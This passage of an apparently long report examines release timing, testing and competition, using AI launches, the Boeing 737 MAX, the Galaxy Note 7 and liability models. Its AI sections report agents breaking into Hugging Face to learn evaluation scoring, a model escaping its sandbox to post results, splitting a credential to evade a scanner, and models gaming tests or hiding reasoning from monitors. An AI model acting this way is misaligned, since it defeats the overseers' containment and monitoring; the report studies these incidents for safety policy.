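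The case for small releases assumes that small changes have small effects. OpenAI expected this update to be fairly subtle. It combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, but together they seem to have weakened the part of the training that limited sycophancy. One of the Mozilla engineers similarly guessed that most Firefox bugs came from combining separately tested pieces of work. The problem may be worse for AI models, because a change in training can alter a model's behaviour in every conversation.

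Iterative deployment worked here in the sense that OpenAI noticed the fault within days and could replace the model for everyone, but it couldn't undo what users had already done on the model's advice. OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to let volunteers try some models first. Its account doesn't mention a rival, so the case is evidence about what tests miss but not about the effects of racing.

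### Shorter tests before launch

The *Financial Times* reported more direct signs of haste that same month, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, but some were now given less than a week for a new model. OpenAI said automated tests and other improvements had made its evaluations more efficient.

Both could be true, because under the release rule a firm that finds faults faster can test for less time and still ship fewer of them. But automation has this effect only on faults that the automated tests cover. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the work.

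The timing of tests matters as well as their length. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked AI companies whether outsiders had tested their models before or after broad use inside the company. One answer was that all external tests for situational awareness, scheming and cyberattacks had come before broad internal use, and another was that external testing had finished only afterwards.

Tests have become harder to rely on. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, but released the models with extra safeguards. The release rule allows a firm only to keep testing or to launch, so it does not cover launching a restricted product.

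### Staged and restricted access

A developer can also restrict who uses a model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could use its hacking ability to secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

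Unlike ordinary testing, restricted access gives defenders time to prepare. If they repair 5% of the remaining flaws each week, a nine-week head start lets them repair 37% before attackers get a similar model. But the developer controls only its own release date. If a rival releases an equally capable model without restrictions after three weeks, defenders will have repaired only 14%.

Governments can also control the stages of a release. In June 2026, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the Trump administration's request, according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". This limits the developer's ability to rush, but its rivals may gain from the delay unless the same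 rule covers them.

Trusted users can help find accidents, but they won't reveal how criminals would use a model. Safeguards against misuse are fully tested only when people who want to defeat them have access to the model. The table compares what each approach can reveal.

| Kind of fault | Long testing | Access for selected users | General release with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and obvious | Usually reveals it | Reveals it, with few people affected | Reveals it, with many people affected |
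| Rare accident | Only if testers create the right conditions | Unlikely with few users | Eventually, through an accident |
| Harmful behaviour that users like | Only with a specific test | Only if somebody looks for it | Possibly, through complaints or visible harm |
| Deliberate misuse | Only attacks that testers think of | Rarely, because users are trusted | Only if the developer can detect misuse |
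| Behaviour the model hides during tests | Unlikely | Only if the model treats this as real use | Possibly, after harm has begun |

A developer can combine the approaches, since each catches some faults the others miss. But none of them reliably reveals a rare or hidden fault before it does damage.

### Harm before launch

Under the release rule, the only cost of a fault that testers find before launch is the cost of repairing it. That is reasonable for a browser, but AI agents can act on the outside world during testing, so their faults could do harm before launch.

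In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The attack happened before launch and harmed an outsider, not a customer that had accepted the risks of a new product.

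OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a milder case. During an internal evaluation, researchers told a model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it also had instructions to submit them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly. The leak was harmless. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

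The same model later split a login credential into two pieces so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. OpenAI suspended internal use of the model, turned the incidents into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions, because each step could look acceptable on its own. It then restored limited access.

OpenAI presents this as a success for iterative deployment, which here began inside the company. Limited use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. The misses included a command to kill every process the model was allowed to stop on a machine, which timed out before it ran. The replays used known failures, so they are weaker evidence about new ones.

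The release rule can also give the wrong launch time when testing is dangerous. In the earlier example, a week of testing cost 5, a fault after launch cost 10, and the firm tested for 44 weeks. Suppose testing also does expected damage of 15 a week because the system may escape. If the firm adds this to the weekly cost of testing, the rule gives a testing time of only 16 weeks. But if the system is just as dangerous in use, the expected damage is 15 a week whether or not the firm launches, and the best testing time is still 44 weeks. The danger should instead affect whether the firm runs the system at all, and how securely it contains it.

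OpenAI's rules partly reflect this. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. At the "High" level, the company must sufficiently reduce the risks before it deploys a model. At the "Critical" level, it also needs safeguards during development, whatever its plans for release. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The following month, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers raised security concerns, according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

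### Keeping strong models inside the company

Some AI researchers now want to stop releasing the strongest models. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at the two companies.

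Keeping a model internal prevents criminals from using it, unless they steal it. It also limits how many copies run and how many people can instruct them. The public could still benefit from the model's work, for instance through scientific results or specialised products.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of the model. The Hugging Face attack, which came from unreleased models, supports this. Internal use may be especially risky if a company gives a model access to its code and research computers. Mills's sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide or misrepresent their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

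Secrecy can also make a race harder to slow. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. If either firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can sometimes restrain each other, because each knows its rival will respond if it sees the other race ahead. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until deployment. Suppose safety research advances at half the firms' top speed and both agree to keep pace with it. A firm that secretly works at full speed for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can see anything.

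That version of the model assumes a hidden system creates neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. If the danger starts earlier, a firm that cheats also puts itself at risk sooner, which should make cheating somewhat less attractive. But if internal models speed up the firm's research, the firm also profits before launch, which makes cheating more attractive.

A policy covering only public releases would therefore miss some of the danger and could encourage firms to keep dangerous systems in private use. Limits on training and internal use would apply earlier. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

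## The Boeing 737 MAX and the Samsung Galaxy Note 7

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In 2016, Samsung withdrew its Galaxy Note 7 phone less than two months after launch because the batteries kept catching fire. Both companies faced a strong rival, and people often cite the two cases as examples of what happens when a company hurries to keep up. But investigators also found causes that more time alone would not have removed.

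### Why Boeing kept the 737

The fullest account of the MAX is the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the report's main findings about the design rest largely on Boeing's own emails and test records.

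In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, an existing aircraft with new engines that promised to use up to 15% less fuel. A month later, the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that Boeing probably wouldn't put new engines on its competing aircraft, the 737. It would more likely design a new small aircraft for the end of the decade, in effect entering late with a better product.

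That plan ended in the spring of 2011, when American Airlines warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. American had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. In July it ordered 260 Airbus aircraft, half of them A320neos. It also pledged to buy 100 Boeing 737s with new engines, a version that Boeing now promised to build. An industry analyst estimated that re-engining the 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

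Entering late would also have been risky. Airlines order aircraft years ahead and keep them for decades, so many could already have committed to a competitor's aircraft by the time Boeing had a new design ready.

### From new engines to a single sensor

The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits low on the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher up, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down when the wings meet the oncoming air at too steep an angle.

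The MAX had two sensors that measured this angle, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and push it down again after the pilots had corrected it.

Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without training in a simulator, which would save airlines money. The chief project engineer told the House committee that this was a "design objective". In a December 2011 contract, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

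This aim affected how Boeing presented MCAS. According to the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, "there may be a greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was new. Employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system. That year, managers also rejected an extra airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it could have led to simulator training.

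### The warnings Boeing had

Boeing employees noticed the main weaknesses of MCAS before the aircraft entered service.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to react when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic" | Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that it told regulators or airlines |
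| December 2015 | An employee asked whether the failure of one sensor could make MCAS malfunction | Boeing kept the single sensor |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, engineers raised concerns about false sensor readings and repeated activation | Colleagues dismissed the concerns |

Official guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds.

In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis for the more powerful version. The chief project engineer, who approved the change, didn't know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly,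 or that a test pilot had reacted too slowly.

The FAA delegates much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer, who are supposed to represent the regulator. At least four of them knew about the slow reaction, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of those who answered said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

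The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel, reached similar conclusions in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to Insurance Journal (2019), it found that too few FAA specialists had worked on the MAX and that they had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS. The FAA therefore couldn't properly judge Boeing's plans for certifying the system, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

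Boeing also left a known fault unrepaired. In August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service, it reported to its software supplier that the light meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the fleet. Boeing postponed the software fix until 2020 and did not tell its customers about the fault until after the first crash. By then it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

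### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018, MCAS activated on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia because of a false reading from a replacement sensor that a mechanic had just installed. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut power to the motor that moved the tail, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but not that the crew had cut the power. The next day, a different crew on the same aircraft counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, 13 minutes after takeoff. All 189 people on board died, and a diver later died while searching for bodies.

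The FAA and Boeing now knew about the fault, but the FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fault would cause about 15 more fatal crashes in an assumed fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 45 years, or one every three years. Since fewer than 400 aircraft were flying then, the estimate implied only about a 1% chance of another crash before mid-March. The second crash came on 10 March 2019, so the estimate was probably far too low.

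In that crash, an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft went down six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 on board. MCAS had activated four times, again because of a single false sensor reading. Investigators disagreed about why this sensor failed. In their final report in 2022, Ethiopian investigators attributed the failure to electrical faults that dated from the aircraft's production. The US National Transportation Safety Board thought a bird had probably hit the sensor, and said the Ethiopian investigators had given too little attention to the crew's performance in their report.

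Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days, and the FAA did not lift its ban until November 2020. The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues. MCAS now uses both sensors and does not activate repeatedly. Boeing also reversed its position on training and recommended simulator sessions for all MAX pilots.

By January 2020, Boeing had put the cost of the 737 MAX crisis at nearly $19 billion. Most of this was compensation for airlines and the cost of slower production, not payments to victims' families.

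### The legal record and the last MAX models

In 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA, but agreed to defer prosecution. The department later decided that Boeing had broken that agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. A judge rejected the plea deal in December 2024. According to Fortune (2025), the rejection helped Boeing, because the two sides then negotiated a settlement without a guilty plea. Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families, and safety and quality measures.

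A district court dismissed the charge against Boeing on 6 November 2025, according to the Justice Department, so no criminal trial has tested the evidence against the company. The following March, a federal appeals court rejected a challenge by victims' families (Fifth Circuit, 2026). It ruled on whether the department had violated the families' rights, not on whether Boeing was guilty. The families then asked the full court to review the decision (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). The only person prosecutors charged, a former chief technical pilot, was acquitted in 2022.

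Most families settled their civil claims, but juries decided two in 2026. They awarded $49.5 million in May to the family of a 24-year-old killed in the Ethiopian crash and $29 million in August to the family of a UN employee, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Boeing må betale millionerstatning til etterlatte etter flystyrt*. During the second case, Boeing admitted in open court that it was fully responsible for that crash (Finn 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*). Subsidiaries of Norwegian Air have also sued, claiming that Boeing overstated the MAX's safety when it sold them the aircraft, and their case was still running in August, according to Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case*.

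The FAA took years to approve the remaining versions. It certified the smallest, the MAX 7, in August 2026 (Gulf News, *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate*), and the largest, the MAX 10, in October, after a five-year wait (Haynes, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification*; Werner, 2026, *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*). The Canadian airline WestJet is due to receive the first MAX 10 in 2027 (Werner, 2026).

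### The Galaxy Note 7

Samsung began selling the Note 7 on 19 August 2016, four weeks before Apple's iPhone 7 went on sale. The Note 7's battery held about 17% more charge than the previous Note's. Citing people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg reported in September that Samsung had brought the launch forward and pressed its suppliers to meet tighter deadlines. Samsung's managers had reportedly heard that the new iPhone would be unexciting and saw an opportunity. Samsung replied that it launches a phone only when the phone is ready.

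Some Galaxy Note 7 phones caught fire within days of their release in August 2016. On 2 September, Samsung announced a recall of 2.5 million phones. It had counted 35 cases and blamed batteries from one supplier. Customers received replacements with batteries from a second supplier, but some of those caught fire too. Samsung stopped making the phone on 11 October.

In January 2017, Samsung presented the results of a longer investigation, alongside three outside companies that had done their own (Samsung, 2017). They found a different fault in each supplier's batteries. The first supplier's casing left too little room in one corner, which bent an electrode and could cause a short circuit. In the second supplier's batteries, welding had left sharp points that could pierce the insulation, and some batteries lacked a protective layer of tape.

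Samsung had estimated in October that the failure would cost it about 6 trillion won (more than $5 billion) in operating profit over three quarters. It later introduced an eight-point battery check, which includes X-rays and taking sample batteries apart, and appointed four outside advisers on battery safety.

Ordinary use of a few test phones would probably not have revealed the fault. The 35 cases were about one in 70,000 of the recalled phones. If Samsung had given 1,000 people the phone for two weeks before launch, it would have had about a 1.4% chance of seeing a fire. Samsung tested 200,000 phones in its later investigation, enough to expect about three fires at that rate. An X-ray could show a bent electrode in a battery that had never overheated, so a better kind of test could reveal more than a longer trial.

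### Was haste the cause?

Boeing's managers felt time pressure. They kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and Boeing rewarded the chief project engineer with stock options for keeping to the schedule. The House committee concluded that everyone on the programme could see the pressure.

But more than four years passed between the 2012 simulator test and certification in March 2017. A test pilot had already called the danger catastrophic, so Boeing hardly needed another month of testing to find it. Under the release rule, a firm repairs the faults it finds, but Boeing's employees knew of this one and did not pass on what they knew. That is closer to the concealment in Ford and Sterman's liars' club than to stopping tests too early.

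The evidence for cost-saving is stronger. Boeing cut 2,000 hours from tests of the aircraft's electronics in 2012 to save money, and the promise to Southwest gave it a direct financial reason to play down MCAS. The amounts at stake were small compared with the eventual loss. If a disaster costs $19 billion, it is worth risking to save $400 million only if the saving raises the chance of disaster by less than about two percentage points. (Other airlines also valued the lack of simulator training, so the true saving was larger.)

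Boeing had the money to be more cautious, since it spent over $60 billion on dividends and share buybacks between 2013 and 2019. So competition probably did more harm by rewarding Boeing for qualities airlines could see than by leaving it short of time. Airlines could compare fuel and training costs before ordering, but they couldn't see that MCAS depended on one sensor.

Weak oversight allowed the design to be approved. Better-informed officials might have stopped it, but the FAA's rules were also part of the problem. After the first crash, a draft FAA review concluded that Boeing had complied with them. Boeing's 787 had similar failures, although it was an entirely new design and reached customers about three years late. Regulators grounded it in 2013 after two battery fires, and investigators found inadequate FAA oversight and faulty safety assumptions. A slower programme with a new design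 might therefore not have avoided these problems.

A Florida repair firm had rebuilt the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, and the FAA later revoked the firm's certificate. The airline's mechanic supplied photographs as proof of the installation, but they showed a different aircraft. These errors help explain how the first crash began, but Boeing's design made it deadly. Sensors on airliners sometimes fail, and the second crash began with a sensor from a different source.

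In Samsung's case, supplier error is the best-documented cause. Samsung still accepted responsibility, because it had set the battery's specifications and failed to catch the faults. Oversight may have been weak here too. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Samsung was the only phone maker that used its own laboratory to certify its batteries for US carriers. There is little evidence that cost-saving played a part.

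The claim that Samsung rushed the original launch rests mainly on Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The investigators explained why the batteries burned but did not establish whether a later launch would have prevented it. Haste is easier to see in the recall. Samsung settled on one supplier's batteries as the cause within two weeks of launch, then distributed replacements long before it understood both faults. It was right to take the first phones back quickly, because they were dangerous, but it could have offered only refunds until it knew the replacements were safe.

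### The launches nobody investigates

Neither case shows how much haste raises the risk of failure, because nobody investigates rushed launches that go well. If 80% of large development projects ran under heavy schedule pressure, and pressure had no effect on safety, there would still be a 64% chance that two unrelated disasters both involved it. Investigators also search a failed project's emails for signs of pressure, whereas similar emails from successful projects stay private.

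Airbus also put new engines on an old aircraft to make the A320neo, and took about five years from announcement to certification, compared with about five and a half for Boeing's MAX. The A320neo has had no similar crashes, so a fast schedule alone can't explain the MAX's failure. The comparison is imperfect because the A320 is a newer design than the 737 and sits higher off the ground, which made larger engines easier to fit. A proper test would compare many hurried and unhurried projects of similar difficulty, as Hill and Stein did for protein structures.

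### Harm, delay and recall

| | 737 MAX | Galaxy Note 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Who was harmed | Passengers and crew, who had not bought the aircraft | Mainly owners, through burns and damaged property |
| Deaths | 346 in the crashes, and one rescue diver | None known |
| From entering service to first serious failure | 17 months | Days |
| From first serious failure to withdrawal | Four and a half months | About seven weeks, including a failed recall |
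| What happened to the product | Repaired and returned to service | Discontinued |
| Company's estimate of its cost | Nearly $19 billion by January 2020 | More than $5 billion |

The Note 7's fault showed sooner than the 737 MAX's largely because so many people were using the phone. Millions of Note 7s were in daily use within weeks, while only a few hundred MAXs were flying after more than a year. A dangerous fault can therefore go unnoticed for longer when few units are in use, even if each failure does far more harm.

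Both companies could reach nearly every plane or phone they had sold. Regulators grounded the whole MAX fleet, and Boeing could then change the planes' software. Samsung recovered about 96% of the phones, and in some countries it used a software update to stop the rest from charging. But Boeing had still not finished repairing MCAS when the Ethiopian flight crashed, more than four months after the first crash, killing all 157 people on board.

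## Who bears the cost of a defect

Boeing and Samsung lost billions of dollars over the 737 MAX and the Galaxy Note 7. Losses that large give a firm good reason to be careful, but they may not match the harm its product does. Buyers can make a firm bear the cost of a defect by paying less for a worse product, and courts can do so by making it compensate victims. Each method works well only under certain conditions.

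### Quality that buyers can see

Even when buyers can judge a product perfectly, the seller may choose the wrong quality. Spence showed this in 1975 for a monopolist that charges everyone the same price. The firm considers what an improvement is worth to its marginal buyer, who is only just willing to buy, because that determines how far it can raise the price without losing sales. It has no reason to consider the improvement's value to keener buyers, who would have bought anyway.

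Suppose a safety feature adds $10 to the cost of each unit. The marginal buyer would pay only $5 for it, but the average buyer values it at $15. The firm leaves it out, although buyers would gain more than it costs. If the marginal buyer instead values the feature at $15 and the average buyer at $5, the firm includes it even though it costs more than buyers gain. This second case might happen if the keenest buyers are experts who can protect themselves.

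*Quality and Imperfect Competition* (Gaudin, 2022) states that, for a given number of sales, a monopolist supplies too little quality if keener buyers value improvements more than other buyers do, and too much if they value them less. To correct this, a regulator would need to know how much the average buyer values quality, and Spence pointed out that prices don't reveal this.

Gaudin found that competing firms can also supply too little quality or too much. They tend to supply too much when improvements mainly take customers from rivals, and too little when one firm's improvement also raises what buyers will pay for its rivals' products. In Gaudin's two-firm example, if an improvement adds 50 cents to the value of the rival's product for each dollar it adds to the firm's own, both firms choose a quality a third below the best level. AI companies could similarly supply too little safety if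 one company's safety record affects public trust in all of them.

### Hidden dangers and harm to strangers

Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, uses an example to show when a market needs liability. These are the costs of one unit of a product.

| | Careless firm | Careful firm |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 10 | 10 |
| Precautions | 0 | 2 |
| Expected accident losses | 9 | 3 |
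| Total | 19 | 15 |

Competition forces each firm to sell at its own cost, so without liability the careless firm charges 10 and the careful firm charges 12. Customers who know the risks and would suffer the accidents themselves add the expected losses to the price, which brings the total to 19 for the careless firm's product and 15 for the careful firm's. The careful firm therefore wins all the business, even though neither firm is liable for accidents.

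If customers can't tell which firm is careful, they choose the lower price, and no firm can afford precautions. The same happens if customers can tell but the accidents harm strangers, because a customer saves 2 by buying the more dangerous product while strangers lose 6. Published safety tests can therefore protect customers, but they protect strangers only if customers care about harm to strangers.

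Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm it causes. The careless firm's costs rise to 19 and the careful firm's to 15, so precautions save money whoever the victims are. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Firms then take the same precautions but charge 12 instead of 15, because they don't pay for the accidents that still happen. If those accidents harm strangers, a customer who values the product at 13 will buy it even though it costs society 15. Negligence rules therefore lead to too much use of products that remain dangerous despite proper care.

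Shavell expects customers to understand the risks of hammers and bicycles better than those of cars, drugs and machines. Business customers usually know more than ordinary consumers, because they buy often and in large quantities. But even expert customers can miss a danger, as airlines did with the 737 MAX.

### Firms that cannot pay

A firm can't lose more than it owns. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages a court might award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could do billions of dollars of damage, but the utility would treat it as a loss of $100 million. It might therefore build a plant that it shouldn't, and then spend too little on safety.

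Suppose an AI company's new system has a 0.1e^(−s) chance of causing a serious accident after s months of testing. The chance starts at 10%, and each month of testing reduces it by about 63%. A month of testing costs $1 billion. The company is liable for all harm, so it minimises

s + 0.1e^(−s) × L

in billions of dollars. L is what an accident would cost the company, which is either the harm or everything it owns, whichever is smaller. The best testing time is ln(0.1L) months, when the company's expected loss has fallen to $1 billion. The best time for society follows from the same formula, but with the full harm in place of L.

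| Company's assets | Harm from an accident | Company tests for | Best for society | Chance of an accident | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $20 billion | 0.7 months | 0.7 months | 5% | $1 billion |
| $5 billion | $20 billion | 0 months | 0.7 months | 10% | $2 billion |
| $100 billion | $10 trillion | 2.3 months | 6.9 months | 1% | $100 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 trillion | 4.6 months | 6.9 months | 0.1% | $10 billion |

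When the company owns $100 billion and the harm is $20 billion, liability works perfectly. When the harm is $10 trillion, another 4.6 months of testing would cost $4.6 billion and reduce the expected harm from $100 billion to $1 billion. The company doesn't do the extra testing, because it can't lose more than the $100 billion it owns. The company with only $5 billion doesn't test at all, which agrees with Shavell's finding that firms take no care if their assets are low enough.

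A close rival increases the risk further. When the company stops testing, the chance of an accident equals the cost of a month's delay divided by what the company would lose in an accident. If the rival raises the cost of delay to $3 billion a month, a company with $100 billion tests for only 1.2 months, and the chance of an accident rises from 1% to 3%. Society would still want 6.9 months of testing and a 0.01% chance, provided that the rival gains whatever the company loses by being late. Limited assets therefore make an accident 100 times as likely as society would want, and the race triples that risk.

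The company may also launch products that cost society more than they are worth. With no rival, it would face $3.3 billion in testing costs and its own expected losses, so it would launch a product worth $5 billion. Even with the best amount of testing, that product would cost society $7.9 billion.

Shavell found that a negligence rule gives judgment-proof firms a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because a firm that meets the legal standard pays nothing. If courts required 3.3 months of testing, the company with $100 billion would comply, and the expected harm would fall to $37 billion. If they required 6.9 months, complying would cost the company more than risking all its assets, so it would test for only 2.3 months. Where liability is the only means of enforcement, setting the standard below the ideal level can therefore protect the public better.

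Shavell considers other remedies. The law could require firms to buy insurance, which works well if insurers can check how careful a firm is and set the premium accordingly. If they can't, an insured firm has even less reason to be careful than one that could lose all its assets. Insurers also probably couldn't pay out $10 trillion. The law could instead require a minimum level of assets, but this would exclude some firms that could pay for the expected harm from their activities but not for an actual accident. Regulators can require precautions directly if they know which ones to require, and the threat of prison may deter managers who would otherwise gamble with a company's money.

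### AI providers and the firms that use their models

In many AI products, one firm supplies the model and another sells a service based on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market with one model provider and several competing customers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice. Each such accident costs the agency money through fines or a damaged reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce accidents by paying for more safety training.

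The agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, so part of its gain comes at their expense. Suppose four agencies sell close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and doubling safety training halves the cost of accidents. Under Tsoy's formulas, they then provide 73% more safety training than would maximise that total.

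Even so, more competitors can make products less safe. With four firms instead of two, each sells less and has less profit to protect. In the same example, the safety training behind each product is about 15% lower than with two firms, as long as the firms do some of the training themselves.

The provider may invest too little in safety training. The training benefits every agency, but the provider negotiates a fee with each one separately and receives only part of the benefit. The agencies might be willing to pay jointly for more training, but separate negotiations prevent them from doing so. Tsoy found that minimum safety standards would raise investment, although very strict ones could drive the provider out of the market.

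Tsoy's analysis covers only ordinary errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, which become rarer in a predictable way as safety training increases, and it explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Safety investment above the level that maximizes the industry's profits could still be too low, because neither those profits nor Tsoy's main measure of welfare includes the harm to consumers. Safety in this model costs money but not time, so no firm can get ahead of its rivals by skimping on it. The results support the view that competition can improve safety when firms pay for their own defects, but they don't extend to harm that firms don't pay for.

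### What liability did to medical implants

If small firms can't pay for the harm they cause, victims may sue a richer supplier instead, and the supplier may then refuse to sell. This happened in the United States after Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Patients with faulty implants sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with a polymer. A leading maker of silicone breast implants also went bankrupt, and patients sued the silicone suppliers. Suppliers began to worry about every kind of implant, and more and more of them left the market.

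*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. It leaves out jaw and breast implants, where the failures themselves might have discouraged research. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. Implant patenting also fell at American firms relative to foreign ones, which could more easily find other suppliers, so weaker demand for implants is unlikely to explain the drop. The suppliers' own innovation didn't suffer, since implants were only a small part of their business.

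In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but they don't weigh this loss against injuries some of those devices might have caused.

Liability doesn't generally reduce innovation. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies in which more liability was, on average, associated with more innovation. In one, large firms with higher liability insurance costs also spent more on research. In the other, their own, medical-device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' malpractice liability. Liability makes new products more expensive to sell, but it also gives firms a reason to invent safer ones.

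Liability may also slow down launches. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that lawsuits led medical-device firms to introduce fewer new products in the affected categories, but not to patent less. The lawsuits also appeared to make firms develop safer devices. If fear of rivals makes firms launch too early, this is roughly the effect one would want. Baumann and Heine (2013) argue that courts could use punitive damages, which exceed the harm done, to offset the competitive pressure to launch too early.

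A company that supplies an AI model to thousands of small firms is in a similar position to DuPont. If it had to pay for harm those firms caused with the model, it would have more reason to make the model safe, but also more reason to turn away customers in risky fields such as medicine. Galasso and Luo mention AI and robotics as fields where suppliers could withdraw in this way.

### Liability in a race to general AI

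Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calculates how much liability it would take to stop two players from deploying artificial general intelligence too early, which Tan defines as AI that can do all human cognitive tasks at superhuman speed. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe, and the player who deployed it receives its value, V, which varies over time. Otherwise both players lose D, whichever of them deployed it. Because the loss is the same for leader and follower, it doesn't affect a player's choice between leading and following. If the winner takes everything, a player in a race deploys as soon as V reaches I/π.

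Suppose I is 10, D is 100 and the system has a 90% chance of being safe.

| Situation | Value at which deployment happens |
|---|---|
| Two players race without liability | 11.1 |
| One player has no rival and counts only its own loss | 22.2 |
| A planner counts both players' losses | 33.3 |

Tan shows that a liability of 2D (here 200) on whoever deploys an unsafe system would delay racing players until V reached 33.3. The liability has to cover the deployer's own loss as well as its rival's. The deployer's own loss doesn't restrain it in the race, because it would suffer just as much if its rival deployed an equally risky system. If the disaster also harmed people outside the race, the liability would have to cover their losses too.

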